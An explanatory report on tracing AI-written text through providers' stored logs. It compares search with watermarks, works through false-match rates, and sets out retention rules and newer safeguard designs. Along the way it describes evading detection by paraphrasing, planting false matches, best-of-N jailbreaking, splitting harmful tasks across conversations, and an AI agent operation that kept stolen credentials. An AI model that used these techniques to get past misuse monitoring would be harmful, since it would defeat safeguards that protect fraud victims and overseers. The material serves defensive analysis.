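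Combining the ratings with the detection rates gives a rough test. If 61% of passages kept their meaning after five rounds and the search found only 25% of all passages, then at least 36% kept their meaning but were missed, which would be a real failure of the search. But if the search found nearly 60%, nearly all the passages it missed could be ones that had lost their meaning. The small experiment therefore supports the critics, while the larger one may support either side. Settling the matter would require ratings and search results for the same passages.

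A better rewriter than DIPPER can change the words repeatedly with less damage to the content. When Sadasivan and colleagues used Llama 2, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters, raters still gave 80% of passages a 4 or 5 after five rounds. A strict standard of equivalence may also be wrong for tracing misuse. If a rewritten version of the bank's letter blamed a "system upgrade" instead of a security fault, a rater might mark it down, but the letter would be just as effective at defrauding customers.

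### Fragments and mixed text

People often use only part of what a model writes, or combine it with their own text. In a test with 2 million stored book passages, Krishna and colleagues found 98.2% of passages when they searched with a full rewrite by DIPPER. The rate fell to 86.2% when they searched with half of an unaltered output, and to 68.8% with half of a rewritten one. It was 56.1% when they searched with text made from parts of two rewritten outputs.

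The loss on unaltered halves comes from the word-overlap score, which falls when one text is much longer than the other. If a 150-word candidate is an exact copy of half of a 300-word output, the score is 300/450, or 0.67, even though every word in the candidate matches.

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) compared a BM25 search with their own watermark on passages of 1,000 tokens. Paraphrasing with DIPPER shortened the passages to about 800 tokens on average. GPT-3.5 often summarised when asked to paraphrase, and shortened them to about 300 on average. The search did at least as well as the watermark on both kinds of rewriting.

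The watermark worked better than the search when the researchers pasted AI text into a longer human document so that it made up 25% or 10% of the total. The search compared the whole document with each stored output, so the human text weakened the match. A longer document could even make the search less accurate. The researchers' watermark detector could instead look for the stretch of text with the strongest pattern.

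They conclude that watermarks are more reliable overall, mainly because their accuracy keeps improving with length. Suppose that the watermark favours a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens at each point, and that after rewriting these tokens still appear more often than chance by a proportion $\varepsilon$. The number of tokens needed for detection is then

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

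where $z$ is how far the count of favoured tokens must exceed chance, in standard deviations. With $\gamma$ at 0.25 and $z$ at 4, a remaining excess of 40% takes 300 tokens to detect, and an excess of 20% takes 1,200. Rewriting that halves the pattern therefore quadruples the length needed, but in theory a long enough text always suffices. The search has no such guarantee.

In practice, many texts are too short for a watermark to be detected reliably after paraphrasing. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested a range of watermarks on texts that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a single round of paraphrasing lowered every watermark's detection rate to below 30%.

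Splitting the candidate into pieces and searching for each one can also avoid most of the dilution. The winning team in the 2026 plagiarism contest tried whole documents and pieces of up to ten sentences, and single sentences worked best. One sentence is usually too short to identify a source, but the team added up the results, so articles that matched many sentences ranked highest. This would help less with very small fragments, because a pasted passage of 100 tokens has only about five sentences.

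Kirchenbauer and colleagues' comparison of watermarking with retrieval used only machine-made changes, so it doesn't show how often retrieval finds text that a person has carefully reworded. They did test the watermark against human rewriting, paying 14 graduate students to paraphrase watermarked text, with prizes for those who removed the watermark best. The students weakened the watermark more than either paraphrasing program did, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average.

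### Why the impossibility proof does not rule out a search

Sadasivan and colleagues proved the theorem behind the ceiling on statistical detectors described earlier, and they present it as an "impossibility result" for reliable detection. Krishna and colleagues reply that their search "directly contradicts" it. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't set a low ceiling for a search.

The proof starts from the fact that, at any threshold, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most *TV*, which measures how much AI and human writing differ. If *TV* is 0.2 and the false positive rate is 1%, the detection rate can be at most 21%. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives the formula for the ceiling. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, *TV* shrinks and the ceiling falls.

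A search checks whether a text is one of the particular texts in the log, not whether it resembles AI writing in general, so the relevant populations are different. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person, a person would almost never independently produce the same 300 words as a stored output. The *TV* between copies of logged texts and independent human writing is therefore close to 1, and so is the ceiling. Sadasivan and colleagues make the same point about watermarks, which also separate the two populations.

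An extension of the proof to paraphrases shows that a detector can't distinguish a program's rewordings of a given text from people's if the two are similar enough. A search doesn't need to distinguish them, because the bank would want the provider to find the original letter even if the fraudster had reworded it by hand.

The more thoroughly someone rewrites a text, the more it resembles what another person might have written independently on the same subject. When rewritten and independently written texts overlap in how closely they match the original, no threshold can separate them. This limit on search depends on how much of the original survives. Better writing by AI models doesn't lower the limit directly, but it may do so indirectly because better models are also better at rewriting.

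### Newer models, translation, summaries and code

The models in the main experiments are now several generations old. No published test appears to have stored the outputs of a 2025 or 2026 model, had another current model rewrite them, and measured the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. A 2024 test by He and colleagues did part of this and included GPT-4o-mini. They stored its answers to 1,300 questions and rewrote them with DIPPER, and the rewritten answers still scored clearly higher than human ones. But the log was small, and DIPPER dates from 2023.

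The closest recent substitute for a direct test is the plagiarism contest described by Greiner-Petter and colleagues. Four models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5, each merged two to four related scientific articles into a new paper. The competing programs received 200 of these papers and had to find their sources among 100,000 articles. The best program combined keyword search (BM25) with embeddings and placed 85% of all sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first hundred. Its top result was nearly always a true source.

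These results suggest that a search can still find a text's source after a newer model has heavily rewritten it. However, the programs only had to rank articles, not decide whether a paper had no source in the collection, so the contest did not measure a false positive rate. The organisers also made the task easier by selecting papers with recoverable traces of their sources.

In one contest, a team added a slower second pass to its search, using a model to re-rank the best matches. The share of sources in the first ten results fell from 65% to 57%. It rose to 67% only when the team blended the new scores with the old ones. The re-ranking model could read only part of a long paper at a time, which may be why its scores alone gave worse results.

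Other recent work tests detectors that examine only the text. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that paraphrasing by GPT-5 lowered the AUROC of every method it tested by more than 10 points. *ARB* (2026), a detector benchmark paper, cites a study by Mady and colleagues in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the performance of trained classifiers by about 12 to 13 points. Neither result shows how well retrieval works on rewritten text, because a search compares the text with stored outputs.

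Translation would probably hurt BM25 most. If the fraudster had the English letter translated into Polish, the two versions would share little except names and numbers. An encoder trained on several languages could still give them similar embeddings, so comparing meanings should work better here than matching words. The provider could also translate the candidate back into English before searching, which would leave only an ordinary paraphrase to match.

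A summary is in the same language as the original but omits most of its words. The closest test is the experiment in which GPT-3.5 shortened passages from 1,000 tokens to about 300. Even if every remaining word came from the original, the overlap score could not exceed 600/1,300, or 0.46. The search still performed as well as the watermark or better, probably because independent human texts scored even lower. A one-paragraph summary of a long report would be much harder to match to its source.

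No one seems to have published a detection rate for searches through logged code. Programmers can rename every variable without changing what a program does, which removes many of the rare words that BM25 relies on. Short functions for common tasks also tend to look alike no matter who writes them. Krishna and colleagues warn that detection may be impossible when a task allows few different answers, and a ten-line sorting function comes close to that. A long program with unusual comments, error messages and structure should be easier to trace.

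## What a match proves and how false matches arise

Suppose the provider's search returns the 3 March record with a score above the threshold. An investigator still has to establish the four claims in this table before concluding that user no. 2208 tried to defraud the bank's customers.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The letter derives from the stored output | Long shared passages, unusual details, no equally close match elsewhere in the log | Both use stock wording or copy an older text |
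| The output came first | The time in the log and the earliest dated copy of the letter | Somebody pasted an existing text into the prompt |
| The account holder asked for it | Login records, payment details, the account's other requests | A stolen or shared password; many users behind one key |
| That person used it | Print orders, postage, bank transfers, seized devices | Somebody else got hold of the text, or nobody sent it |

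Each claim matters only if the ones above it are true, so uncertainty accumulates. An investigator who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones above it, can be only about 66% sure that all four are true.

### From an account to a person

Criminals steal many AI accounts. IT Brew (2026) reported an IBM finding that infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers, took 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. ChatGPT reportedly had 800 million weekly users, so a randomly chosen account is unlikely to be one of those stolen. But fraudsters have good reason to use other people's accounts, so the stolen share is probably much higher among accounts that turn up in fraud cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* puts the total for passwords of all kinds at 1.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

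An investigator might check whether the request fits the account's earlier conversations, but this helps less if someone who stole the account has read them. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) describes malware that stole keys, configuration files and memory logs from an AI assistant, which exposed the assistant's users to impersonation.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid people to share their credentials and make them responsible for all activity under their account. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also forbid customers to share one login among several users or to resell access to an account. But these rules are not evidence of who typed a prompt. If a family shares a password despite the rules, its log looks just like one person's. Products built on a model can also serve thousands of users through a single API key, as the correspondence firm does,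 and the provider's log then identifies only the firm.

A chatbot's log provides little evidence for the last claim. In a report on Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI described an operator who used a few ChatGPT accounts and kept reworking the same code across conversations. OpenAI took this as a sign of continuing development, but said it could not independently verify anything that happened off its platform. An agent's log can provide more. The correspondence assistant ordered the printing itself, so its log shows that somebody had 40 letters sent.

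### Stock answers, short texts and famous passages

A high score doesn't always mean that one text derives from the other, because models give similar answers when many people ask the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models the same 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

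Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from the shared question. Among pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question explains only part of the similarity.

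The two groups disagree about whether AI makes writing more uniform. The reply is more worrying for a log search because a person's answer to the same question might also score above 0.8 against a stored output. Neither paper measured human answers, and both used newer encoders than the P-SP encoder in the retrieval experiments, so a provider would have to measure how human answers score for itself.

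Stock answers can also lead to the wrong account. OpenAI warns in its terms that output "may not be unique" and that other users may receive something similar. If 500 accounts received nearly the same letter, the search still returns the one with the highest score, and changing a few words in the candidate could change which account it returns. Krishna and colleagues count a detection whenever the best score passes the threshold, whichever record it belongs to, so their detection rates don't measure this error. An investigator should check how many other accounts match almost as closely.

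Short texts match by accident because there are few ways to write them. Suppose a text is so conventional that a model would choose each token with 90% probability. The model would then produce the whole text 12% of the time if it were 20 tokens long, 0.5% of the time at 50 tokens, and 0.003% of the time at 100 tokens. A person who writes the same conventional sentence has a fair chance of matching something in a large log.

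Long exact matches can still mislead if the model has memorised the passage. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address. If a model recites it for one user, the speech enters the log, and the search will flag every later copy as the model's work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting the same two books nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic served to customers.

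Those researchers set out to extract books, but in ordinary use long copied passages are rare and short ones are common. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models everyday writing tasks and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the output. On average, 8% to 15% of a model's text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. For encyclopedia-style prompts, the figure was over 27%. Human writing for comparable tasks usually contained no such strings, although some film reviewers had plagiarised heavily.

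About 0.01% of the outputs contained a copied string of 1,000 characters. If the same share held for ChatGPT, its log would have grown by 250,000 such outputs a day in July 2025.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the provider also search the model's training data. A text that appears in both the training data and the log is probably memorised. This check works for text by Lincoln, but it will become less reliable as training data includes more text that earlier models wrote.

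### Pasted and planted text

People often give a model their own writing to improve. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing was one of the three most common topics of conversation. According to a summary by the United Nations University, users ask ChatGPT to modify, edit or translate their own text in two-thirds of writing requests.

Suppose somebody writes a 300-word complaint and asks a model to correct it, and the model replaces 12 words. The log now contains a near copy of the complaint. If the writer sends the original, its word overlap with the stored output is 0.96, higher than most paraphrases of AI-written text would score. If the writer sends the corrected version, the match is genuine, but it would still be misleading to say that AI wrote the complaint.

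The same mechanism lets one person cause a false match for another person's writing. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who asks a model to paraphrase a student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, so a later search flags the student's original. In their experiments, the attack worked every time, even without access to the log.

Comparing dates catches the simplest kind of false match. If the student handed in the essay on Monday and the output dates from Tuesday, the essay can't have come from that output. But a housemate or co-author may have seen the essay before it was handed in and put it into the AI, in which case the output would have the earlier date. Dated drafts, emails or version history would then help the student, but not everyone keeps them.

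The account field can also help, because it would show the teacher's account rather than the student's. A search that returns only yes or no, which Krishna and colleagues recommend to protect other users' privacy, would leave out the account. Someone with access to the full record would therefore have to check it before anyone made an accusation.

Comparing the prompt with the output covers many of the remaining cases. Aerni and colleagues had a similar problem, since a model may repeat a quotation the user supplied. For each string they found online, they subtracted the longest part it shared with the prompt. A provider could do the same with a match and count only the words the model contributed. For the complaint, that would leave 12 of the 300 words.

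This check shows that the text existed before the request, but not who wrote it. For example, a user can paste in text from another company's model. The check also works only if the provider kept the prompt, and the log suggested in the European code would not contain it.

### How many flags are right

Even without planted text, the share of flags that are right depends on how many of the checked texts came from the system. Let $\pi$ be that fraction, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

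$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 texts, using the 80.4% detection rate and 1% false positive rate from the test on 15 million Wikipedia-style outputs.

| Texts that came from the system | Found | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 402 | 95 | 81% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The search is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, a person whose text it flags is almost certainly innocent, because there are so many more human texts that it could flag by mistake.

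A search is therefore more useful for following up a suspicion than for screening everything. If the bank has reason to think that one in five letters like this comes from this provider's model, a flag raises the probability from 20% to 95%. After the same flag on a letter from an ordinary day's post, the probability would be much lower. A 310-word exact copy and a text that scores just above the threshold both count as flags in the table, but the exact copy is far stronger evidence.

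Krishna and colleagues say that 1% is probably too high in practice. For 95% of the flags in the last row to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 24,000, assuming the stricter threshold still caught as many AI texts. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the provider would have to test about 70,000 texts known to be written by people and get no false flags. Texts from before 2020 would qualify, but they cover older subjects, so they may resemble recent outputs less than today's human writing does.

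### Why the size of the log matters

Let $p$ be the chance that a human text accidentally matches one particular stored output. If the matches are independent of each other, the chance of at least one accidental match among $N$ outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table shows how small $p$ must be to keep this chance at 1%, and what happens if the log grows but the provider doesn't change the threshold that was right for 15 million outputs.

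| Stored outputs | $p$ needed for a 1% risk | Risk if $p$ stays at 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% |
| 150 million | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 × 10⁻¹² | 63% |
| 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Nearly 100% |

At the July 2025 rate, ChatGPT would produce a trillion outputs in 400 days.

Forensic scientists know that searching a larger database makes a false match more likely. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) uses the same formula for marks on cut wires and for database searches. It cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. The database was so large that it contained an unusually close print from the wrong person.

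Vanderplas and colleagues also warn about comparisons that nobody counts. An examiner matching a wire to a blade slides the wire along the whole cut and so makes at least 15 comparisons, though it looks like one. Splitting a candidate text into pieces also adds comparisons. If a provider searches for each of a letter's 15 sentences separately, with a 1% risk of a false match each time, the risk of at least one false match is about 14%. Vanderplas and colleagues want every report to state how many items the examiner searched and how many results came back, and a provider could easily report both numbers.

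DNA databases offer a way to limit false matches. In *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, Laurent, Burgers and colleagues (2026), from INTERPOL's DNA unit and a software company, argue that any fixed threshold lets through too many false matches once a database is large enough. They multiply the false positive rate of one comparison by the number of comparisons to get the expected number of false matches. The database's operator decides how many are acceptable, and the program sets the threshold accordingly. But geneticists can calculate the chance of a coincidental match from how common each DNA variant is. No comparable frequencies exist for text, so an AI provider has to estimate that chance by experiment.

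Real logs also violate the formula's assumption that outputs are independent. If 10,000 stored outputs are versions of one stock answer, a human text will tend to match nearly all of them or none. These outputs therefore give far fewer than 10,000 separate chances of a false match, and the formula overstates the risk.

A more serious problem is that $p$ differs between texts. A letter about a family quarrel has almost no chance of an accidental match, while an answer to a popular exam question could match any answer the model has given to it. A false positive rate of 1% could mean that every text has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, or that one text in a hundred is certain to be. In the second case, the errors would repeatedly affect people who write about common subjects in a conventional way. Laurent and colleagues faced a similar problem with DNA, because people from the same subpopulation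 share variants more often than overall frequencies suggest. Simulations that ignore this produce too few coincidental matches, so Laurent and colleagues accounted for it in theirs. A provider could likewise test its threshold separately on essays, business letters and news reports.

Krishna and colleagues expect limited harm from having many stored outputs on the same popular subject, because long texts diverge quickly even when they begin alike. The search also compares a text with one stored output at a time, and a single output is less likely than a hundred together to cover everything in a human essay. Both points are reasonable for a 1,000-word essay, but they apply less well to a 60-word product description, so a person who writes one is less protected from a false match.

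### What a failed search shows

Suppose the bank thinks the letter is equally likely to have come from this provider's model or from somewhere else, and the search finds nothing. If the log is complete and the search finds 80.4% of rewritten texts, the probability that the letter came from this model falls from 50% to 17%. If the log has only half of the model's outputs, because the rest have expired or the provider never kept them, the probability falls only to 38%. If the log has a tenth, it falls to 48%, and the bank has learned almost nothing. In all three cases, the letter could still have come from another company's model.

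An exact copy always scores 1, so if a search of a complete log finds no match, the letter is not an unedited copy of a single output from the model.

One argument Krishna and colleagues make for keeping logs is that a provider sued over a harmful text could use its log to prove its innocence, by showing that the text is not in it. This would work only if the other side accepted that the log covered every product and customer, including those with zero data retention, and that nobody had deleted the record. The provider would have both a motive and the means to delete it, so its word alone would not be enough. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes and deletions, would help, as would having an outside expert run the search. Even then, the search could not rule out that the text was a rewritten output, because it sometimes misses those.

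A failed search of an accused person's own account helps them even less, because they could have used another account or provider. A successful search may help them more. For example, the student could answer the accusation directly with a record showing that the teacher's prompt contained the essay.

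## What AI companies keep and for how long

How long a provider keeps its logs depends mainly on the kind of account. The fraudster in the invented case used a business product, so the provider may have kept the letter for 30 days or not at all. If the fraudster had used an ordinary chatbot account, the provider could have kept the letter for years.

### Consumer accounts

Consumer chatbots store conversations so that users can return to them. The table gives the terms of three large services as of late 2025.

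| Chatbot | Default period | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats that OpenAI needs for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years for chats the user lets Anthropic train on; up to 2 years for flagged chats and 7 years for their safety scores |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes them |

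At that time xAI also removed deleted Grok chats within 30 days, Microsoft kept Copilot chats for 18 months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek set no fixed period.

These periods give an investigator plenty of time if the user doesn't delete the chat. A careful fraudster would delete it, and the provider would then have up to 30 days to find it unless a classifier had flagged it. Copies kept for training last longer, but if the provider has removed the account details, they can only help show that its model wrote a text, not who asked for it.

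### Business accounts and zero data retention

Businesses often connect their software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Their requests may contain their clients' secrets, so providers offer some of these businesses zero data retention (ZDR). AWS's *Data retention* defines ZDR for Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service that offers models from several developers. In Bedrock's strictest mode, AWS doesn't write prompts or responses to durable storage or share them with the model's developer. The text is still held in the computer's memory while the model runs, and a classifier can check it there.

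Providers keep some data even under ZDR. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and reserves the right to store text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. In the bank's case, an Anthropic-style ZDR contract could leave the provider with the entry "Fraud, low severity" but not the letter itself. Nobody could match a text against that entry, but it might support an existing suspicion about the correspondence firm.

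The next table gives the main business terms. The entries for Claude's most capable models come from Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and those for Bedrock come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Service | What the company keeps | Exceptions | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Longer where the law requires it | 2026 |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | No prompts or outputs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | August 2026 |
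| Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | Prompts and outputs, at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary ZDR for eligible Fable customers | November 2026 |
| Earlier Claude models with ZDR | Classifier results | Text needed for legal reasons or to combat misuse | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | Prompts and outputs, up to 30 days, held by AWS | ZDR until 31 December 2026 for some customers | November 2026 |
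| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Full ZDR for eligible customers who request it | November 2026 |

Google kept traffic from its paid Gemini API for 55 days in 2025, also to look for abuse.

The difference between the last two rows affects whether an output can be traced. If the bank's letter had come from an OpenAI model on Bedrock, AWS would have kept it only if a classifier had flagged it. A letter that looked like ordinary correspondence would not have been flagged, so AWS would have had no copy to search.

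### Why Anthropic began to require 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to all customers, while Mythos is for approved partners. Anthropic required 30-day data retention for both, including when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this rule overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements.

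Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance, 300 of them give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that checks each request separately may miss the successful one, because its wording got past the safeguards. A system that can also examine the other 299 can detect the attack much more easily.

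Attackers can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a person asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic documented a real operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The two companies agree about the problem but chose different remedies.

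A provider could try to detect such patterns from classifier scores alone, but scores record only what the classifier was built to detect. If Anthropic learns of a new technique on 20 June, it can run a new classifier on stored text from the previous 30 days, while the old scores might contain no sign of the technique. I think this is the best technical reason for keeping the text.

None of this shows that 30 days is the right retention period. If an attacker spreads the steps over two months, the records of the early steps can be deleted before the attack ends. Neither company appears to have published how many more attacks 30 days of text would reveal than a week of text. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be "unpopular with customers" and said it posed real risks to the business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too.

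Automated systems do most of the review. The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to see a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Reviewers' tools also prevented copying and downloading. The current version allows human review through "a controlled access path" and gives flagged content as one example of what people may review, which leaves room for other grounds. It no longer mentions the limits on copying. In both versions, Anthropic promises to keep a tamper-proof record of every time a reviewer opens a conversation.

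The exceptions to deletion also changed. In June, Anthropic could keep text past 30 days if the text was part of a safety investigation. Under the current wording, an automated flag is enough, so Anthropic may keep more of the text that investigators are likely to want.

### What customers objected to

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers generally accepted that data retention helps to catch attacks, but many could not easily use a model that required it. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Some rules also limit who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Banks and law firms have staff trained and cleared for that work, but those staff do not include Anthropic's reviewers.

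Customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock also complained that AWS required them to opt into data sharing before they could use Fable 5. Many had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, quoted AWS's warning that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" and argued that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock. But Anthropic had told customers on its June help page that retained data would stay in their AWS environment.

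The arrangement lasted only until 12 June, when AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026). When Fable 5.1 arrived, AWS kept the data itself. HKU SPACE's copy of the AWS launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, describes a mode in which Amazon staff do the human review and Anthropic receives no data. This answered the complaint about Anthropic, but another company still held 30 days of the customer's text.

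### Two designs that leave the text with the customer

On 19 August, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across related interactions while the customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

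In both cases, automated systems examine the interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant text, so it may have to give up some privacy to defend itself.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The published descriptions give this sequence:

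1. The customer sends a request and the model answers.
2. The prompt and output go into the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
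4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect it from storage or through an API.
5. The customer's staff look up the conversations in their own log and decide what to do.

In both designs, the customer controls the keys, but the provider's software still has to read the text to find a pattern. The provider promises that no employee will read it. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the head of information security at Wells Fargo is among the customers who welcome this division of work.

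The table compares the new designs with the 30-day rule. Its EFS entries are for a customer who chooses all three optional controls (customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review).

| | 30-day rule | EFS | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the second option |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
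| What the automated check reads | Retained prompts and outputs | A rolling window of prompts and outputs | Related prompts and outputs |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged text, through controlled access | No text | Category and severity, but no text |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |

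Anthropic's announcement says that flags go directly to the customer but does not mention what Anthropic receives. Sending flags to the customer works well if a thief is using the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but less well if the customer is the one misusing the model.

Outsiders cannot yet check how well either system works. OpenAI's central claim is that it can trace patterns without anyone at the company reading the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that this claim depended on technical details OpenAI had not published. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible and expects verification to be the hard part. Gogia also notes that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some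 information. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges for systems of this general kind.

### Where the roll-outs stand

EFS reached public beta in late November 2026. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November. Two days later, Pogorelec wrote that EFS was supported on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft's service would follow. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay for their storage.

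While they waited, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Real-time classifiers still checked each request, but Anthropic did not keep the 30 days of text it had called essential in August. On Bedrock, this interim arrangement is due to end on 31 December. It was never available to customers outside the enterprise programme, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June rule would still apply to them.

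OpenAI planned to begin its roll-out and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, neither the paper nor news of a wider roll-out appears to be public.

### Harm that comes to light after 30 days

The companies chose 30 days to catch misuse while it is happening. An investigator who starts from the harm often arrives later. Suppose that undiscovered harm is equally likely to come to light on any given day, and that half of all cases come to light within $m$ days. If the provider keeps each record for $R$ days, the share of cases in which the record still exists at discovery is

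$$1-2^{-R/m}$$

| Half of cases discovered within | Record kept 30 days | Record kept 90 days | Record kept 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 88% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 50% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 90 days | 21% | 50% | 94% |
| 180 days | 11% | 29% | 75% |

The bank noticed its letter on day 17, but a customer who pays into a false investment scheme may not notice the fraud for a year. The investigator also needs time to identify the provider and persuade it to search. If that takes a week, the 50% in the second row falls to 41%.

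The provider deletes each record 30 days after the request, so the earliest records of a long operation are lost first. If an attack begins on 1 March and the victim discovers it on 15 April, the log goes back only to 16 March. The investigator may see the theft of the data but not how the attacker got in.

Providers can keep flagged text longer than other text, so the evidence that survives depends largely on what the classifier flagged at the time. As a result, providers are least likely to have records of the misuse they missed. Keeping all text longer would fix this, but providers would also store far more innocent people's text, and customers have already resisted 30-day retention.

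### When the customer holds the evidence

The Stack reported that customers using EFS would store the data under their own retention policies, so they can keep their logs for longer. A bank that keeps its records for years could do the same with its AI logs, and would then have better evidence than a provider that deletes everything after a month.

But the customer may also be the party under investigation. Suppose the correspondence firm had used EFS. The firm would hold the letter, the user's number and the print order, and its own staff would have received any alert. If the bank later claimed that the firm had ignored a warning, the firm would control most of the evidence about its own conduct. It could delete the log or let it expire unless it had a legal duty to keep it. According to CBINEWS, Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of forensic work to the customer.

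A provider also has a conflict of interest in keeping the logs, since an investigation may concern its own model or safeguards. When AWS keeps the log for a Claude customer, neither the customer nor the model's developer holds the evidence. AWS earns money from both, but it has less reason than they do to hide what either of them did.

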